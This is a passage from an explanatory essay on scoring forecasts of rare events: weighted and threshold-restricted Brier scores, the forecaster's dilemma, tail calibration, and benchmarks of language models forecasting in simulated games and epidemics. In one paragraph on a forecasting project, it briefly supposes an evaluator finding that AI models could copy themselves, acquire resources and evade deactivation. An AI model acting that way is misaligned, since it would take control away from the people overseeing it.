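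Net benefit requires a threshold, and doctors often disagree on one. Guidelines on tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer, have recommended it above a risk of 1.66% or 3%, and 2% is also common in the literature. Flores and colleagues therefore average the loss only over plausible thresholds, from $a$ to $b$. To compute this, they move every forecast below $a$ up to $a$ and every forecast above $b$ down to $b$, take the Brier score, subtract the score that a perfect forecaster would get after the same adjustment, and divide by $b-a$. A log version works the same way.

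They tested this on breast-cancer data, using two logistic regressions and two versions of XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. They modified one XGBoost model to use a 2% decision threshold during training.

| | Three standard models | Model built for a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log score | 0.155–0.156 | 0.193 |
| Brier version, thresholds 1.66%–3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
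| Log version, thresholds 1.66%–3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model is the worst on the ordinary scores but the best in the range where doctors make the decision, with losses about a fifth lower. The event is rare, with a base rate of about 2.7%. A forecaster who always predicted that rate would score 0.0263, and the standard models barely improve on that. *The continuous net benefit* (2026) also proposes a measure for comparing medical models over a range of decisions, to be used alongside the full curve.

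Narrowing the range of thresholds makes errors at low probabilities count for more. If the Brier score covers only thresholds from 0.1% to 5%, saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds about 9% to the base-rate forecaster's loss, instead of 0.8% over the full range. But a restricted score is proper, not strictly proper. With the breast-cancer range, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get the same score because both fall below the lowest threshold, 1.66%, so no doctor with a threshold in the range would act on either.

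### The weighted Brier score

Zhu and colleagues keep every threshold but give more weight to the ones that matter. Their weighted Brier score is

$$\int_0^1 L(c)\,w(c)\,dc$$

where $L(c)$ is the average loss at threshold $c$ and $w(c)$ describes how common that threshold is among users. Equal weights give half the ordinary Brier score. As long as every threshold has some weight, the score is strictly proper. The weights depend on the threshold and never on the outcome. Multiplying the penalty whenever the event happens would instead reward forecasters for exaggerating. The journal version, *Weighted Brier Score* (2025), takes the same approach.

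The score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, as the ordinary Brier score does. In place of the squared gap between a forecast $p$ and the true frequency $q$, it uses the extra loss that users suffer by acting on $p$:

$$d(p,q) = \left|\int_p^q (q-c)\,w(c)\,dc\right|$$

Only users with thresholds between $p$ and $q$ decide differently, so only they contribute to this quantity. Weighted reliability is its average between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, and weighted resolution is its average between the base rate and the observed frequencies.

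Zhu and colleagues show the effect with a million simulated cases. They make two flawed versions of a perfect model, one that overstates risks above 50% and one that understates risks below 50%. Their weights for low thresholds come from a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, here 2 and 5.

| | Overstates high risks | Understates low risks |
|---|---|---|
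| Half the ordinary Brier score | 0.1068 | 0.1068 |
| Its reliability term | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| Weighted Brier score | 0.1077 | 0.1227 |
| Its reliability term | 0.0009 | 0.0158 |

The ordinary score doesn't distinguish the two models. A score that puts more weight on low thresholds penalizes understating low risks much more heavily, and the whole difference between the models' weighted scores comes from calibration. In another simulation, two perfectly calibrated models have the same AUROC (0.831) and the same ordinary Brier score, but their weighted scores are 0.096 and 0.073. That difference comes entirely from resolution, because one model separates patients better at low risks.

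A score that weights errors by their consequences addresses a practical problem with reporting calibration and discrimination separately. An evaluator who has an AUROC and an ECE for each of two models has no way to combine them, as Flores and colleagues point out. Zhu and colleagues create this problem with records of 3,384 prostate biopsies. They give one model an extra simulated predictor but train it on partly wrong biopsy results. It has a higher AUROC than the model trained on the correct results (0.78 against 0.76), but it predicts far more cancers than occur. The ordinary Brier score slightly favors the correctly trained model, by a margin that chance could explain. With weights suited to patients for whom missing a cancer is about seven times as bad as a needless biopsy, the correctly trained model is clearly better (0.088 against 0.096, where lower is better).

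Those weights follow a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8, which peaks at a threshold of 12.5%. Although they favor low thresholds, they put too little weight on very low ones to be a good choice for rare disasters. Thresholds below 5% get about 7% of the weight, hardly more than the 5% they get under the Brier score, and thresholds below 1% get only 0.3%. With these weights, saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% would add about 0.14% to the base-rate forecaster's loss, even less than under the ordinary Brier score.

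### Scoring rules as rewards in training

Developers also use scores to train forecasters, so the choice of weights could affect what a model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, from August 2026, trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events in separate runs, each with one of five strictly proper scores as the reward. The five were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two scores with beta weights. Beta(2,8) uses the weights from the prostate example, and Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight on thresholds near 50%. The model produced eight forecasts for each question, and training reinforced those that scored better than the average of the eight.

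The researchers then tested each version on 965 new questions:

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

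Training with any of the rewards helped, and the differences between rewards were mostly smaller than the gain from training. Calibration varied most across rewards. The Beta(8,8) reward, which gives almost no weight to thresholds near 0 or 1, barely changed expected calibration error (ECE).

Most of these results come from a single training run per reward, so small gaps may be luck. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier training three times each, the Brier-trained model's lead on the Brier score disappeared (0.1662 on average, against 0.1651 for log), and the average AUROC was the same to four decimal places. The log-trained models kept their advantage on the log score in every run and had a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066). A statistical model of the errors also suggested that the log-trained models' forecasts had less random variation, while the Brier-trained models drew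 more information from the evidence.

These results don't test the claim that a reward with more weight on low thresholds improves forecasts of rare events. The answer was "yes" to 28.5% of the test questions, and there are no separate results for rare events. The ECE uses ten equal bins, so it averages forecasts of 0.5% and 9% together. The researchers limited all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the log score's penalties where it differs most from the other scores. The Beta(2,8) reward weights thresholds more heavily than the Brier score does only between about 1.6% and 38%.

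### Disputed costs and extreme penalties

People who disagree about how harmful a miss is will disagree about the score. A company that runs a chatbot may care more than a regulator does about annoying its customers, and if it chooses the weights, it can choose ones that favor its own model. Even people who share values can have different thresholds. Zhu and colleagues give the example of cancer surgery, which a younger patient might accept at a 10% risk of progression and an older one only at 20%. At a 15% risk, only the younger patient should then have the operation.

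Assel and colleagues reply that the judgment can't be avoided. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics above a 5% risk of infection implicitly treats an untreated infection as 19 times as bad as a needless prescription. Using the Brier score also involves a judgment, because it gives equal weight to all thresholds, including those above 50%.

When users have different thresholds, the weights can reflect how those thresholds are spread. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the spread by showing doctors a series of patients with their estimated risks and asking whom they would treat. Flores and colleagues doubt that practitioners can justify the exact shape of a beta distribution and prefer a plain range, which only requires agreement on which thresholds would be too low or too high. For a public comparison of models with many kinds of users, the Murphy curve is the safer choice because readers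 can look up their own threshold.

A threshold also works only if users can act on every case above it. If 1,000 requests exceed a 1% threshold and a reviewer has time to check only 200, it is best to check the 200 most suspicious. Flores and colleagues recommend ranking measures, such as precision among the top 200, for decisions with a fixed quota like this.

Another objection to the log score is that a single question can decide a comparison between forecasters. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. The second forecaster's log score on that question is worse by 4.6. That cancels the average gain from giving calibrated forecasts of 82% or 18%, instead of 50%, on about 21 other questions. Under the Brier score, the second forecaster does worse by 0.02, about a fifth of the average gain on one of those other questions. The economist Reinhard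 Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, rejected the log score because it treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin".

The defense of the log score, that overconfidence about a disaster deserves a severe penalty, fails if the record is wrong. Suppose the true chance of danger is 1 in 10,000, and annotators wrongly mark 3 in every 1,000 harmless requests as dangerous. About 0.31% of requests then count as dangerous. A forecaster who always says 1%, a hundred times too high, gets a better average log score than one who correctly says 0.01%. The correct forecaster still gets the better average Brier score, and would until the recorded rate passed about 0.5%.

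A floor on the forecasts limits the penalty for any one question, to 6.9 with the 0.1% floor in the training study. But forecasters then have no reason to distinguish 0.1% from 0.001%. That is harmless if nobody would act on a risk below 0.1%, but a user for whom a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should act once the risk reaches 0.01%.

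## Whether rare events can be given more weight without rewarding false alarms

In 2009 an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila killed 309 people. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each for not warning the public, though the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the trial as an example of how people tend to judge forecasts only after a disaster. If nobody checks forecasts when no disaster happens, the best policy is to predict disaster every day, and honest forecasters look worse than alarmists. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

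Scoring only the cases where the event happened, or counting those cases more heavily, can keep ordinary cases from dominating the average, but it also rewards forecasters for exaggerating the event's probability.

### Counting events more heavily

Suppose an evaluator uses the Brier score but multiplies the penalty by $w$ whenever the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $q$ then has an expected penalty of

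$$wp(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $wp(1-q) = (1-p)q$, so the best report is

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

If squared errors count 100 times as much when the event occurs, a forecaster who believes its probability is 1% minimizes their expected penalty by reporting about 50%. The expected penalty for that report is 0.50, compared with 0.98 for an honest 1%.

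| Believed probability | Best report, w = 10 | Best report, w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

As the weight on cases where the event happens grows, the report with the best expected score approaches 100% for any event the forecaster thinks possible. The extreme version of this weighting scores only the cases where the event happens.

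Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the same formula gives the best report. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proved more generally that a proper score becomes improper if the evaluator multiplies it by a weight that varies with the outcome. For a forecast of a whole distribution, the best strategy is to multiply each outcome's true probability by its weight and rescale so the total is 1.

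This kind of weighting multiplies the odds of every forecast by $w$, so it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged. Anyone who knows $w$ can divide the odds by it to recover the forecaster's actual probability. The weighting does harm when people treat the reported number as that probability. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a user should act when the probability is above 1%. But if the evaluator also counts events 99 times, forecasters will report more than 1% whenever they believe the risk is above about 0.01%. A user who acts on those reports would count the severity of a miss twice and accept up to about 9,800 false alarms to catch one event.

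To make a classifier more sensitive to a rare class, developers often duplicate the class's training examples, drop examples of the common class, or use SMOTE, which creates artificial rare examples from real ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites work by Goorbergh and colleagues on logistic regression in which all three methods made models strongly overestimate the rare class's probability. The methods did not raise AUROC, and moving the decision threshold improved the balance between misses and false alarms just as much. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reported a calibration measure. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that calibration got steadily worse as the rare class was oversampled more aggressively. A formula can correct the probabilities after common examples are dropped, but it fails for SMOTE, which also changes what the rare examples look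 like.

### How an exaggerator beats a perfect forecaster

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the dilemma with 10,000 simulated outcomes that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance is predictable and the rest is noise. They compare a perfect forecaster, who knows the predictable part, with an unconditional forecaster, who knows only the long-run distribution, and an extremist, who also knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

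| Mean squared error (lower is better) | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. When the outcome is 3, the perfect forecaster's prediction averages only 1, because most of what made the outcome so high was unpredictable noise. The extremist's prediction averages 3.5, which is closer. If most of the variance were predictable, the perfect forecaster would do best on the extreme cases too, so the dilemma is most serious for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes.

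It also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011 using the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which evaluates a forecast of a whole distribution. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and $y$ is what happened, the score is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

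where the last term is 1 if $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. It is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most $z$?", added up over every possible $z$.

For growth four quarters ahead, a model whose parameters change over time scored 0.329 and a simpler one with fixed parameters scored 0.359. On the worst tenth or so of quarters, when growth was below 0.1%, the ranking reversed, with scores of 0.970 and 0.870 respectively. For inflation on extreme quarters, all four models absurdly seemed to be worse at predicting the current quarter than at predicting one four quarters ahead.

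### Weights fixed before the outcome

An evaluator can safely give a question extra weight if the weight is the same whether the answer turns out to be yes or no. Multiplying both penalties by the same number doesn't change which probability is best to report.

This is enough to fix the dilution in the earlier set of 50 coin flips and 50 rare questions with a 5% base rate, where a forecaster who improved somewhat on the coin flips beat one who foresaw every rare event. Multiplying the scores on all the rare questions by 5.3 gives the base-rate forecaster a score of 0.25 on both halves. The forecaster who is perfect on the rare questions then wins with an average of 0.125, against 0.20 for the one who is better at coin flips. The 5% has to come from past data, because a base rate calculated from the answers would make the weight depend on the outcome again.

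Choosing which questions to score works the same way, because leaving a question out gives it a weight of zero. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows how a selection rule can go wrong. A weather agency wants to know whether system B predicts heavy rain better than system A, and B's operators see A's forecast before they issue their own.

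- If the agency scores only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, B should always forecast the average for such hours, however unlikely heavy rain is.
- If it scores hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, B can raise a forecast to 20 mm whenever it expects that number to beat A's, which adds a favorable case to the comparison.
- If it scores only hours when A forecast at least 20 mm, B can't influence the selection, but A's operators can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

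Selecting questions is safe when the choice depends on something that neither side controls, such as the season, the location or a risk rating made in advance. A test built on simulations can even select questions by their known probability. Lerch and colleagues point out that grouping one forecaster's cases by stated probability to check calibration is also harmless, because events given a 10% chance should happen 10% of the time.

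Giving rare questions extra weight doesn't make the Brier score less lenient toward errors at low probabilities. The remedy is to put more weight on low decision thresholds, as the weighted Brier score does.

Scoring forecasts by the losses from the decisions they lead to can penalize misses heavily without rewarding false alarms. Suppose each of 10,000 cases has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and the loss is 0.99 for a miss and 0.01 for a false alarm. Acting then makes sense only when the chance of danger is above 1%. With honest forecasts, the user doesn't act, and the total loss averages 9.9, from about ten misses. If the evaluator instead counted each dangerous case 99 times in the Brier score, a forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting about 9%. A user who believed that number would act on all 10,000 cases, and the loss from false alarms would average 99.9.

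### Forecasts of a quantity

For quantities such as temperature or rainfall, Gneiting and Ranjan put the weight inside the CRPS:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

The evaluator sets the weight for each $z$ beforehand, so it doesn't depend on the outcome $y$. Each $z$ is a separate yes-or-no question, so this is another case of weighting questions in advance, and the score stays proper. To concentrate on heat above 40°C, the evaluator gives a weight of 1 to every $z$ above 40°C and 0 to every $z$ below it.

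*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a forecast centered on 41°C when the local record is 40°C. If the temperature reaches 43°C, the forecast loses points for giving too little probability to such extreme heat. If it reaches only 38°C, the forecast still loses points for a false alarm, because it gave an 84% chance to a new record.

In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the extremist again does worst on this threshold-weighted score, with 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. The unconditional forecaster gets 0.019, so the score penalizes exaggeration much more than lack of knowledge. It is also unaffected by differences between forecasts below the threshold. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore adds it to the ordinary score, and the combined score is strictly proper.

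Many forecasts are a single number, such as 25 mm of rain. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasize extremes for these, but Taggart later found one. He splits the squared error at a threshold $a$ into a part for low values and a part for high ones. For a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$, the high part is

$$S_2 = (y-a)_+^2 - (x-a)_+^2 - 2(y-x)(x-a)_+$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ means that negative values become zero. Forecasters minimize the expected value of each part by reporting their true mean, so they have nothing to gain by exaggerating. In Taggart's example with 10,000 simulated outcomes, two systems have similar total errors, 4.14 and 4.02. Above a threshold of 10, their errors are 3.53 and 1.36, so the second system is clearly better there.

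Honest forecasters gain nothing from false alarms under this score, but its balance between misses and false alarms may not suit everyone. With a threshold of 20 mm, a forecast of 15 mm followed by 25 mm of rain receives a penalty of 25 in the high part of the score, while a forecast of 25 mm followed by 15 mm receives 75. The penalties differ because the score averages the regret of users who act at different levels above 20 mm. Users who acted on the false alarm got 5 to 10 mm less rain than they needed to justify acting, while those who failed to act before the heavy rain got at most 5 mm more than they needed.

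### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI weather models with a leading physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics model tends to do better when the evaluation covers only the records that occurred, but the AI models generally do better on weighted scores that include every case.

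The AI models predict too few records, so most of their losses come from misses. The physics model predicts records more often and loses more from false alarms, which are left out when the evaluation covers only records that occurred. These results don't settle which model a user should prefer. Biegert and colleagues point out that Taggart's score can penalize false alarms three times as much as equally large misses, and that it arguably favors AI models because they are trained to minimize squared error.

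Van Velthoven and colleagues also question an earlier conclusion that AI models can't extrapolate beyond historical records. It was based on evidence that the models underestimated record-breaking weather by more as the records became more extreme. Even an ideal forecast of the average would do that, as the perfect forecaster in Lerch and colleagues' simulation does. When Van Velthoven and colleagues tested AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, using scores that included false alarms, those systems beat the physics-based one on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. Their advantage on wind records shrank as the records became more extreme.

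### Calibration in the tail

A weighted score ranks forecasters, but it doesn't show whether their probabilities for extreme outcomes can be trusted. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) proposes a check that uses only outcomes above a threshold and is still fair to an honest forecaster. For each of these outcomes, the evaluator calculates what share of the probability forecast above the threshold lies below the outcome. If the forecasts are right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who expects losses just above $1 billion when they often reach $11 billion would have too many shares near 1.

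This checks only the severity of events, not how often they happen. A forecaster could give disasters a tenth of their true probability and still pass, as long as its forecasts of their severity were right. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend a separate calibration plot for whether the event occurs.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, combine both requirements in a definition of tail calibration, which concerns what happens as the threshold becomes more and more extreme. They check how often events occur with the ratio

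$$\frac{\text{number of events}}{\text{sum of the forecast probabilities}}$$

which should be close to 1. For the forecaster who says 0.1% on 10,000 questions with 100 events, the ratio is 100/10, or 10. The Brier score barely registers that error, but this ratio makes it obvious.

Forecaster A, who says 1% every time, gets a perfect ratio of 1 across all 10,000 cases. To catch this kind of failure, Allen, Koh and colleagues suggest splitting the cases by information that was available in advance, which here could be Forecaster B's forecasts. Among the 200 cases that B considered risky, A's forecasts imply two events but 80 happened, a ratio of 40. Among the other 9,800, A's forecasts imply 98 events but only 20 happened, a ratio of 0.2.

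### Miss rates and false-alarm rates

The share of disasters that a forecaster missed is still worth knowing, as long as it is reported with the false-alarm rate. Finley could have cut his miss rate from 45% to zero by forecasting a tornado every time, but his false-alarm rate would have risen from 2.6% to 100%.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports both misses and a proper score. At 5,778 weather stations, 50–52% of records exceeded every simulation in the two AI systems' forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based system. A developer could lower that figure just by making the forecasts more extreme. But the AI systems also improved the Brier score for records, by 7–10% at 72 hours and 16–19% at 84 hours, so more false alarms alone don't explain the lower miss rate.

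Combining the two rates into a target brings back a hidden assumption about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In Peirce's score, the share of tornadoes caught minus the false-alarm rate, each tornado that Finley caught adds 1/51 and each false alarm subtracts 1/2,752. A forecaster who wanted the best score would warn whenever the chance of a tornado was above 1.8%, as if a miss were 54 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable, but it comes from how rare tornadoes were that spring rather than from the damage they did.

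### Which proposals survive

Evaluators can give rare cases more weight without rewarding false alarms if they fix the weights before anyone knows the outcome. They can apply the weights to whole questions, to extreme values of a quantity or to low decision thresholds. Weighting the events themselves rewards false alarms, whether evaluators do it by multiplying the penalty for a miss, scoring only actual disasters or rewarding a low miss rate.

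None of the valid methods makes up for a lack of events. If a small test contains no events, a forecaster who always said 0.1% will do at least as well as one who always said 1%, however the evaluator weights the thresholds. Lerch and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations, where threshold-weighted scores at very extreme thresholds often favored whichever forecast gave the extremes less probability, even when it was the worse forecast.

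Lerch and colleagues also found that the ordinary log score was often as good as the weighted scores, or better, at detecting which of two forecasts was right. In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025) consider comparisons that deliberately ignore differences between forecasts outside the region of interest. They prove that the most powerful test for these comparisons uses a version of the log score that treats all outcomes outside that region as a single outcome. The two results can both hold, because in Lerch and colleagues' main comparison one of the two forecasts is exactly right everywhere, so ordinary outcomes help to identify it. With real forecasters, ordinary outcomes are useful evidence about the extremes only if forecasters who are right about ordinary outcomes also tend to be right about extreme ones.

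## Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to rare ones

If the forecasters who do best on ordinary questions also do best on rare ones, an average score is a fair proxy for skill on both. Tetlock and colleagues expected the advantage of good forecasters to shrink as events get rarer, but could not say how quickly. Real outcomes seldom show whether skill carries over, because a test of ordinary size contains too few rare events.

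### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1% to each of $n$ independent questions, and none of the events happens. If the true probability were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A record of 100 questions without an event is therefore compatible with a true probability of up to 3%, thirty times the forecast of 0.1%. Supporting a claim of "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000 questions without an event.

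Fewer questions are enough to expose a forecast that is far too low. If a forecaster says 0.1% on each of 300 questions and the true probability is 1% for each, there is an 80% chance that at least two of the events happen. If 0.1% were right, that chance would be under 4%.

Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but disasters often happen together. Suppose 3,000 questions are about whether particular banks will fail, and the banks fall into 100 groups of 30 that always survive or fail together. A year without failures then counts as only 100 observations, and the upper bound goes back up to 3%.

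These numbers also concern only whether the forecasts are right on average. To tell which of two forecasters is better at identifying the riskier cases, an evaluator needs enough cases where the event happened. At a base rate of 1%, getting 50 of those takes about 5,000 questions, while Metaculus used 99 questions in its spring comparison of bots and professionals.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

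For some of the most important questions, no such record can exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked more than 100 experts and superforecasters about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants gave the probability that humanity would go extinct by various dates, and the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the results for 2100 in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

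| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe killing at least 10% | 20% | 9% |

Nobody can score the extinction forecasts fairly, even in 2100. If humanity survives, the 1% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and the 6% forecast gets 0.0036. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to calculate a score. The lower forecast therefore gets the better score whenever one can be calculated, even if the higher forecast was closer to the true probability. The catastrophe forecasts have this problem to a lesser degree, but a century provides only one observation. Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

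The tournament's short-run questions offered a partial substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and QuALITY (reading of long texts). That is a reason to doubt both groups' picture of AI, but because they share the error, it does little to show which of them to believe about extinction. A forecaster can also be wrong about the pace of AI and still right about its dangers.

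Participants in a later project did not expect short-run questions to settle the matter either. The project brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25% and others, the sceptics, at about 0.1%. They said how their estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. In expectation, the answer to the best of these questions would close only about one percentage point of the gap. One question was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but gave it only about a 1% chance. Their expected change was therefore less than 0.01 percentage points.

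### Rare questions in simulated worlds

A simulated world can be rerun, which removes the shortage of events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on three simulations: Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity; FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations compete; and Starsim, an epidemic model.

The researchers pause a simulation, give the models a written report on its state and history, and ask what will happen next. They then continue the simulation 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers. If a plane crashes in 12 of the 1,000 runs, the probability of a crash is about 1.2%. An evaluator can then compare a forecast with that probability instead of with a single outcome.

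Both games include rare questions, where the event happens in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of them. On common questions, with probabilities between 5% and 95%, the score is the squared distance between the forecast $f$ and the true probability $q$. On rare questions, where squared errors are too small to separate forecasts well, Lee and colleagues use the expected extra log score, measured in bits:

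$$q\log_2\frac{q}{f} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-f}$$

When the true probability is 1.5%, saying 5% costs 0.025 bits, saying 0.1% costs 0.039 and saying 30% costs 0.42.

| | City, common | City, rare | Strategy game, common | Strategy game, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 983 | 940 | 750 | 300 |
| Mean true probability | 28% | 1.5% | 50% | 2% |
| Models that beat a constant forecast | 23 of 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
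| Models that beat the base rate | 17 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| Correlation with general capability | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

The constant forecast is 50% on common questions and 5% on rare ones. The last row shows the correlation between the models' ranking on the questions and their ranking on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

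All 24 models overestimated the probability of the rare events in the city. Their mean forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, against a true mean of 1.5%. More capable models overestimated by less. Forecasting 5% every time would have lost 0.035 bits per question, less than the 0.048 lost by the best model, GPT-5.5. That comparison is unfair to the models, however, because the constant forecast relies on the fact that no probability in the set exceeds 5%. The base-rate forecaster doesn't use this information, only the average for the same question in other cities. It lost 0.124 bits, and 16 models did better.

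The way the researchers chose the rare questions explains some of the overestimation. Suppose ten cities look identical in the reports. An event has a 2% chance in nine of them and a 52% chance in the tenth, because of something the reports leave out. The best possible forecast from the reports is 7% for every city. But a test that included only the nine rare cases would count that forecast as an overestimate, because the true chance in those cities is 2%. Selecting questions by their true probability avoids this problem only if forecasters have enough information to work out that probability.

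The strategy game shows how large this effect can be. On its rare questions, the true mean is 2%, but the base-rate forecaster, which knows only how often similar things happened in other games, averages 17%. The models average 21%, so most of their apparent alarmism also appears in the base-rate forecasts.

### One ranking that carried over and one that reversed

In the city, skill on common questions carried over to rare ones. Lee and colleagues' published ranks on the two kinds of question correlate at about 0.76, and the same five models rank highest on both. An evaluator who had seen only the common questions would have picked good models for the rare ones.

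The strategy game gave nearly the opposite result, with a correlation of −0.70. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on rare questions and 22nd on common ones, and GPT-5 Nano ranked second and 23rd.

Good results on rare events probably came from giving low probabilities to everything, rather than from a special talent for rare events. The models' forecasts were a poor guide to which events in the strategy game were likely. Across the common questions, they had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. The models differed in how high their forecasts were overall, and those with low forecasts did well when the true probability was low and badly when it was high.

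Lee and colleagues also asked 50 questions about events with a probability of at least 95%. The chance that such an event doesn't happen is 5% or less, so a model with real skill at forecasting rare events should do well on these questions too. Sonnet 5 ranked 21st on them and GPT-5 Nano ranked last.

Results from the two games suggest that skill carries over to rare questions when a forecaster has real skill on common ones. Without that skill, a forecaster who habitually gives low probabilities can still rank well on rare questions, which looks like discrimination only until the evaluator includes likely events. The evidence is limited to two games, and skill carried over in the one whose disasters follow simpler rules. Some of those disasters occur at a fixed rate, and others depend on features of the city, such as whether a quantity has passed a threshold.

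### What the simulations leave out

The replays start from the complete state of the game, but the models receive only a text report, so some of their error was unavoidable. The epidemic simulation shows that the models could still have made better use of the report. Lee and colleagues put numbers printed in it into the standard equations for the spread of a disease, and only seven of the 24 models predicted new infections better than those equations.

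The researchers also limited how much the models could reason. Where possible, they used the lowest reasoning setting and put up to 50 yes-or-no questions in one prompt. They tried a higher setting with seven models on 200 common questions from the strategy game. Five of the seven improved, but all still did worse than always answering 50%. They did not test this on rare questions. In the city, the researchers also told the models that they would be judged by Brier score, which gave them little incentive to be precise about low probabilities.

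The games are simpler than the real world, and models have probably read about them in training. They also don't test the rarest events. In 826 of the 3,000 city questions, the event never happened in 1,000 replays. By the rule for clean records, each of those events could still have a probability of up to 0.3%. The researchers left these questions out of the rare set, so the results don't show how well a model can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

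### When more capable models forecast worse

In most of the evidence so far, general capability helps on rare questions, or at least does not hurt. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) reports a class of problems where it does hurt. These involve a quantity whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as infections in an epidemic or prices during hyperinflation.

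They tested 29 models. Each gave five percentiles for the future value, from the 10th to the 90th, and the researchers scored them with the CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better:

| Data | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
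| Simulated epidemics, growth then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth, then a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

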